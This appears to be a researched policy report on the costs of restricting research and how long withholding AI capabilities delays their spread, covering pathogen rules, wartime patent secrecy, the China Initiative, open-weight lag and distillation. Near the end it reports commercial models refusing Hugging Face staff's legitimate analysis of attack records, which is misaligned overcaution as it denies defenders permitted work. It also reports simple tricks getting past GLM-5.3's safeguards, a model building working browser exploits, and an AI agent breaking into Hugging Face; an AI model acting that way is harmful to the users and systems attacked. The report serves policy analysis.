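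The total number of papers rose, so the laws did not end research in the field. New scientists entered it after 2002, but many soon left. Some of those who left may have been students who had finished their degrees. Dias and colleagues did not find this pattern of entry and early departure among *Klebsiella* researchers. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola.

Other evidence suggests that the rules took up researchers' time and money. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20 per cent of researchers working with the listed pathogens said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. A few prominent scientists announced that they would stop working with the pathogens.

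### Wartime secrecy orders

The secrecy orders that silenced a few cryptographers in 1978 were too rare to study statistically. But during the Second World War, the Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. The wartime orders imposed the same restrictions as the later ones, but inventors had no right to appeal.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) estimates the programme's effects by comparing secret inventions with public ones from the same year and technical field. The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders together in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years longer than one from early 1945. Gross therefore examined how the difference between secret and public inventions changed over the war. As a check, Gross repeated the analysis for about 13,000 inventions that officials had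 considered for secrecy but left public, and found no comparable pattern.

Among firms without government research contracts, a secret invention from 1945 was nearly 15 per cent more likely than one from 1940 to be cited in a later patent. Most of that gap came from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the gap then faded. Other inventors eventually built on the older secret work, but Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing.

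Firms that received many secrecy orders were also less likely to patent in the same field after the war, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government contracts accounted for most of the difference. The 1944 and 1946 product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont listed almost none of the new chemical terms that had first appeared in secret patents, but about a tenth of those from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy.

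Patent records cannot show whether a firm stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks some firms did cut back on inventing, because large firms could have switched to trade secrets more easily, yet their patenting changed less. Officials chose more important inventions for secrecy, so Gross relied on how long each order lasted rather than simply comparing secret inventions with public ones.

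The policy did achieve its purpose. New technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in books than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped.

### Stem cells and uncertain funding

President George W. Bush's stem cell policy of August 2001 was much milder, and its purpose was ethical. Scientists could spend federal money on human embryonic stem cell research only if the cell lines (self-renewing cultures) already existed. States, companies and private donors could pay for work on new lines, but laboratories had to keep that work physically separate from anything with federal funding.

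*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the papers that cited 16 founding papers on stem cells and compared them with those that cited 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had also pioneered RNA interference in 1998, but Bush's policy did not apply to it. If growing foreign competition alone had caused the decline in American stem cell research, American research on RNA interference should have declined similarly.

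American follow-on research on stem cells was about half the expected level in 2001, relative to foreign work and after allowing for the trend in RNA interference research. It was 59 per cent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Stem cell research at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that attracted about $50 million from donors within two years. Research elsewhere in the United States recovered only partly. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues held up well after 2001, presumably because those colleagues could use cells and money that the Americans could not.

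The first fall came surprisingly early. Bush announced the policy in August 2001, and a project usually takes six months to a year to produce a paper, so most of that year's papers came from work that began before the announcement. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists had already held back because the 2000 election left them unsure whether the government would fund the research. If so, scientists abandoned lawful projects before any new rule existed. But something else may have reduced American output that year, and the sample is only 16 founding papers.

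The result also depends on which field is used for comparison. When Furman and colleagues used other kinds of stem cell research instead of RNA interference, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because scientists could easily move from embryonic cells to adult or animal ones. Some of the research that appears lost may therefore have shifted to those other cells.

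### The China Initiative

In August 2018 NIH asked American universities to check whether their scientists had undisclosed foreign funding or affiliations. In November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage.

Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Many of the cases concerned undeclared Chinese posts or income rather than spying, and several collapsed, including one against Gang Chen of MIT. The NIH investigations had involved at least 214 scientists by July 2021, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that at least 54 reportedly lost their jobs. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022, but funders kept investigating researchers.

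Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared two groups of life scientists in the United States: 35,140 who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had collaborated only with scientists in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties published about 2 per cent fewer papers than the comparison group's trend would predict, and their life-science papers received about 10 per cent fewer citations.

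The 214 scientists known to be under investigation were fewer than one in 150 of those with Chinese ties, far too few to explain a fall of that size. The decline was no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than at others. Many people who had received no letter and faced no charge therefore seem to have changed their behavior. Most of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with China, and several had changed subject. Some said they could legally continue but feared that a mistake on a form would lead to an investigation. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one had almost closed their laboratory.

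Covid-19 makes these estimates less certain, because China's strict controls may have disrupted work there more than elsewhere. But the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. Citations are also an ambiguous measure, because other scientists may have become less willing to cite papers by people with Chinese ties, even if the papers were just as good.

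Research in China suffered too. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024) compared researchers in China who had often worked with Americans to those who had often worked with Europeans. Citations fell by 13 per cent more in the American-linked group. Researchers in that group replaced some of their American co-authors, but with less influential ones. The estimate covers all the US government's 2018 restrictions on collaboration, so it does not isolate the effect of the China Initiative.

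Aghion and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at top American universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16 per cent had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. About three in five of these researchers, or roughly one in ten of all those with recent research involving China, gave the China Initiative as a reason.

Fewer studies have counted departures. Jia and colleagues found suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese ties became more likely to leave the United States, but they had to infer moves from the addresses on papers, and the numbers were small. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports widespread fear among Chinese-origin scientists about routine academic work, and *Presumed Competent* notes that some were considering leaving. Surveys of intentions probably exaggerate the eventual loss, because leaving is much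 harder than considering it.

The effect on students may be larger, because they have not yet settled anywhere. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn et al., 2024) estimates that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019, and that those who did come became 4 per cent less likely to stay. Visa policy and the quality of Chinese universities, among other things, also changed in those years, so the China Initiative cannot account for all of the decline.

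### Which restrictions cost most

No study varied one feature of a restriction while keeping the rest the same, so these cases can only suggest which features do the most damage.

Vagueness about what a restriction covers seems to matter a great deal. American stem cell research apparently fell while scientists were waiting to learn the rules, and it recovered under a policy that many of them disliked but could plan around. Scientists with Chinese ties told Jia and colleagues that they had to keep consulting administrators because the rules kept changing. Regulators of dangerous pathogens have learned to be more precise. They at first applied the same controls to every agent on their list, but in 2010 they began reserving the strictest controls for the agents that would do the most harm, which made up 13 of the 65 by 2015.

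Secrecy harms people who never hear about the restricted work, because they cannot build on it. Gross's estimates suggest the loss grows with the length of the secrecy order. But Gross found no detectable loss of citations for inventions by firms with government research contracts. Those firms could ask permission to share a secret with other trusted firms, especially military suppliers, and this sharing may have let others build on it.

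The evidence on slow licensing is weaker. Scientists told Dias and colleagues that transferring pathogens, particularly to foreign partners, had become slow and tedious, yet most thought collaboration in the field had increased. Nobody separated the effects of waiting from those of security equipment and paperwork. Delay probably does the most harm when a student's time or a short grant runs out before approval comes.

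Singling out researchers by nationality or ancestry spreads fear well beyond the people under suspicion. Avoiding forbidden experiments does not protect a researcher who is suspected because of where her parents live. The rules on disclosing foreign income applied to everyone, but the investigations fell overwhelmingly on people with ties to China. Jia and colleagues found that among scientists with such ties, those with Asian surnames lost more citations on NIH-funded work than the others did. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH's director, acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

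Money and connections reduced the damage in several of these cases. Harvard found donors, and large firms changed course less than small ones after the war. A restriction can therefore drive out the people least able to work around it even if the field's total output still looks healthy.

### How far this applies to AI

The stem cell case is probably the best guide to what would happen if governments stopped funding some kinds of AI research. Companies already pay for most of the work on leading AI systems, and they would keep doing so. University groups without rich donors would lose the most, and some of their members would join the companies. Cutting the funding might then do little to slow dangerous research while making more of it secret.

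The pathogen figures are less relevant to AI because a laboratory that studies anthrax needs locked freezers, special ventilation and staff with security clearance, whereas much AI research needs only computers. Rules on access to model weights could impose similar costs on the few places that hold them, but a rule about publishing papers would not.

The China Initiative studies may understate how much selecting researchers by nationality would harm AI research. In Jia and colleagues' data, a field whose share of joint US–China papers was four percentage points higher typically had a citation loss about six points larger. AI depends heavily on researchers who trained in China, so a rule that excluded them from leading labs could reduce their citations by more than 10 per cent. It would also force some of them out of the work entirely, which NIH did to relatively few people.

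AI research moves faster than any of these fields, which makes it harder to compare with them. American stem cell research needed about six years to recover, and Gross's missing inventions would have appeared within three or four. An AI method can be out of date sooner than that, so work that researchers postpone for two years may have no value when they return to it. But an AI researcher who has to drop one topic can often start another within weeks, because there is no laboratory to rebuild.

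Nobody has yet made a similar comparison for the cryptographers who complained in 2026 that AI models had begun refusing their requests. It should be possible to count papers on attacking encryption before and after the new safeguards, and compare them with papers in a branch of mathematics where researchers use the same models but the safeguards don't affect their work.

### When a loss is worth bearing

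Supporters of restrictions can accept all these estimates and still think the restrictions are worthwhile. Suppose a rule wastes a tenth of the work in a field that costs $1 billion a year, a loss of $100 million. If it also lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in 10,000, the expected benefit is $100 million too, and any larger reduction in risk would produce a net gain. The Covid-19 pandemic cost far more than a trillion dollars. By this reasoning, stopping 11 virus projects for three years would have been worthwhile if it made a laboratory-made pandemic even slightly less likely.

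The argument is sound, but it needs an estimate of the harm averted, and none of these studies provides one. Gross comes closest by showing that wartime secrets mostly stayed secret, but does not show that Germany or Japan would have used them. Laboratories handling the listed pathogens reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but there may have been none without the rules either. The immunologist Arturo Casadevall and the microbiologist David Relman have also warned that pathogen rules could increase the danger by slowing work on vaccines and treatments, in which case the wasted tenth of the field might include the research that would have stopped the disaster.

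In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate the listed pathogens, and they rated the security checks on staff as the most effective part of the rules. People who had left the field in protest presumably did not answer, but this level of support is still striking given how many had complained about the rules.

The harm done by the China Initiative was much harder to justify. Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that the initiative had produced very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. Prosecutors may have deterred some thefts, though nobody can count them. But a clear rule on declaring foreign income, with time to correct old forms, would have dealt with much of the conduct in the academic cases and frightened far fewer people.

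## How much time withholding buys

Estimating how much harm a restriction averts requires knowing roughly how long it delays the spread of a capability. The best-measured delay is the lag between closed models, whose developers keep the weights, and open-weight models. In 2026 researchers' estimates of this lag ranged from three to ten months, and much of the disagreement comes from how they tested the models.

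### The lag between closed and open-weight models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when a developer posted the weights of a model that scored no higher. The Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

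For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the research group Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. The test favours open-weight models, because one counts as level with a closed model if it wins just 5 per cent of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

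The measured lag also depends on the choice of questions. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers of open-weight models probably train harder for the public tests. Part of the difference may come from the testing itself, since people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies, which sometimes run open-weight models badly.

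For dangerous capabilities, skill at hacking is more relevant than an average over many subjects. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and frontier models on 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry used Epoch's hacking index for a similar comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish.

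| Ability | Date of estimate | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| General, one index | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| General, another index | January–May 2026 | 4 to 6 | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
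| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Barry |

It is unclear whether open models are catching up. Through most of 2025, AISI measured their lag in hacking at six to ten months, and by July 2026 it had narrowed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the narrower lag has since "broadly held". Moonshot posted Kimi's weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. But *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag in general capabilities was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since.

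All these estimates count from a closed model's release, but the leading labs often have stronger models they have not released. The lag between the most capable model in existence and the best one anyone can download is therefore longer than the table suggests.

The figures are a fair guide to how long a lab can keep comparable weights off the internet by withholding its own, but a poor one to how long it can keep a method secret. Open-weight developers may also lag because they have fewer chips, less data or less money, so some lag would remain even if every lab published everything. Commey also points out that the lag between release dates is not the same as the time a particular attacker needs to obtain a substitute, which nobody has measured.

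### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that the model's scores rose when it reasoned for longer. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, and it reached several of the same benchmark scores. DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had trained the model, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. It posted the weights under a permissive licence, along with six smaller models.

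OpenAI's secrecy thus kept the method from DeepSeek for at most 4.3 months. Everyone else waited hardly any longer, including groups that would never have worked out the method themselves, because DeepSeek published it. How long a weak group must wait depends mostly on the least secretive strong group. OpenAI kept its lead, however, because it had already announced a successor, o3, in December.

R1 is an imperfect example of independent rediscovery. OpenAI had already shown that the goal was achievable and had named the general approach, which by Wiener's reckoning is half the work. DeepSeek may also have learned directly from OpenAI's models. Mahmood, a think-tank witness, told a House committee that DeepSeek had created R1 that way, and Just Security concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Neither source shows how much R1 depended on OpenAI's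 answers.

### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. The researchers described this work in November 2024, two months after o1-preview appeared. They did not need to know how OpenAI had trained o1, so keeping that secret could not have stopped them.

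In February 2026 three American labs accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's staff had asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces the kind of material that OpenAI had hidden in o1. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs.

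The US government later made similar accusations. In September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named six companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, ABC News reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), China's commerce ministry told reporters that distillation was a neutral technique that American firms also use. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, for instance when a lab makes a cheaper version of its own model, but complains that the Chinese labs used fraudulent accounts and broke its terms.

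People disagree about how much of the shorter lag comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Counting exchanges does not settle the question, because a small number may be enough. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, but the Shanghai team had needed only about 5,000 answers.

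A student model does not acquire all of its teacher's abilities through distillation, and collecting and using answers on a large scale still takes advanced chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled abilities may not hold up as labs become better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But blocking it also burdens honest users. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because distillers had exploited those accounts most. A lab can prevent distillation almost completely only by giving the model to very few people, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

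### How soon somebody else finds it

Even a method that never leaks may not stay secret, because other groups are looking for it. Suppose, for illustration, that each group searching for a withheld method has a 5 per cent chance of finding it in any month. A single group would take 20 months on average. With five groups, the chance that all of them fail in a given month is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.23. The expected wait is the reciprocal of that chance, about 4.4 months. With 20 groups, the monthly chance rises to 0.64 and the expected wait falls to about 1.6 months.

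The calculation assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently, but real laboratories read the same papers, hire one another's former employees and often share the same mistaken ideas. If five groups were so alike that they always succeeded or failed together, they would take as long as one group alone.

Uncertainty about the method's difficulty also matters. Suppose the method is equally likely to be fairly easy, giving each group a 9 per cent chance of finding it each month, or very hard, giving each a 1 per cent chance. The average chance is still 5 per cent, but five groups would take about 2.7 months in the first case and 20.4 in the second, an average of 11.5.

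| Assumption | Expected wait with 5 groups (months) | With 20 groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent groups, 5% a month each | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Independent groups, 10% a month each | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Difficulty unknown, 1% or 9% a month each | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| All groups succeed or fail together, 5% a month | 20 | 20 |
| Publication, if one independent group in five would publish | 20 | 5.4 |

The last row counts the months until someone who has found the method publishes it. A lab that finds the method may also keep it secret, in which case more groups have it but the public still does not. DeepSeek's decision to publish R1's method mattered as much as its success in building the model.

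AI systems that do research could shorten the wait by letting each group try many more ideas. If they doubled each group's monthly chance of finding the idea, five groups would need about 2.4 months instead of 4.4. They could also let small teams join a search that once required a large laboratory. Mythos Preview found the weakness in HAWK within days, so a large speed-up is plausible in fields where checking an idea takes few resources. The speed-up would be smaller for training methods that can be tested only in large, expensive runs.

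AI would also make the groups less independent. A thousand copies of one model may try much the same ideas, and rival labs whose models improve together may reach a result at about the same time. This probably helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption within months of each other. The groups with the strongest models would gain most, so AI might shorten the wait before another leading lab finds the same result more than the wait before anyone else does.

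### When a short delay is worth having

A few months are valuable if someone can use them to remove the danger. The best example is the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, which let defenders look for software flaws first. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which benefits from the comparison, but the order of events supports their account. Defenders had about four months in which no open-weight model could build such attacks.

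However, finding a flaw protects users only once the repair reaches them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on repairs to the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered. The model worked out the flaws from the repairs and built working attacks on six recent versions, using about $1,000 of computing. An attacker could have read files on a user's computer once the user opened a web page. Once a repair is public, the useful delay may therefore end well before a restricted model becomes available to everyone.

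Commey states the condition precisely. A head start helps only if defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders finish at an average yearly rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's assumed λ of 0.95, defenders who need six months on average to make a repair (μ = 2) have about a 52 per cent chance of making use of a six-month head start. Doubling the head start to a year raises the chance to 64 per cent. Cutting the average repair time to two months (μ = 6) with a six-month head start raises the chance to 84 per cent. On these invented but reasonable figures, faster repair helps defenders more than longer secrecy.

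Replacing an encryption standard takes much longer than patching a browser. A three-month delay would help a little, while a two-year delay could protect a lot of new traffic.

A delay is much less useful when there is no flaw to fix. If a lab withholds a method that cuts the cost of training models by a third, nobody can use the delay to develop a patch against cheaper training. The delay helps only if people use it for something else, such as writing rules or testing the models that the method makes possible.

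Withholding can also delay defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the open-source AI company. As Commey recounts, the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack. The commercial models they tried refused, apparently because the records contained real attack commands. Staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. If a policy had kept every model of that quality private, they would not have had it.

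### Many secrets, and the chips to use them

Someone who favours withholding could accept these figures and reply that labs keep many methods secret at once, so the combined delay is much longer than the delay from one secret. Suppose a leading lab has ten secret methods, and rivals need an average of 4.4 months to find each. If each method builds on the one before, rivals need an average of 44 months to find them all. If they can search for all ten at the same time, they need about 12 months on average, the time it takes to find the slowest one.

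The measured lag offers little support for this argument, although the arithmetic is sound. Leading labs have published less since 2023, yet Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose only from three months to four. Followers may not need every method, because they can find substitutes or use distillation to skip some steps. DeepSeek and other open-weight developers also publish their methods, which helps other followers keep up.

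A constant lag can matter more if progress speeds up. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a closed model can finish doubles every 5.5 months, so with a lag of 4.4 months, the best closed model can finish tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If the doubling time fell by half, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long, which would put an attacker using the older model much further behind.

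Computing power also limits who can use a capability once it spreads. Moonshot released the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A small hospital could download the weights but have no way to run them. Training a model with a secret method takes far more chips than running Kimi K3.

Some researchers expect this advantage to shrink. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses a finding that cheap and expensive models score increasingly alike on several common measures as both use more computing. But those measures have a ceiling, so two models that both score nearly 100 per cent on a test may still differ greatly on harder work that the test leaves out.

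Running a finished model is already cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Attackers do not need to own the chips, because hosting companies rent out open-weight models. A shortage of computing power therefore protects a secret training method much more than it contains a model whose weights are already public.
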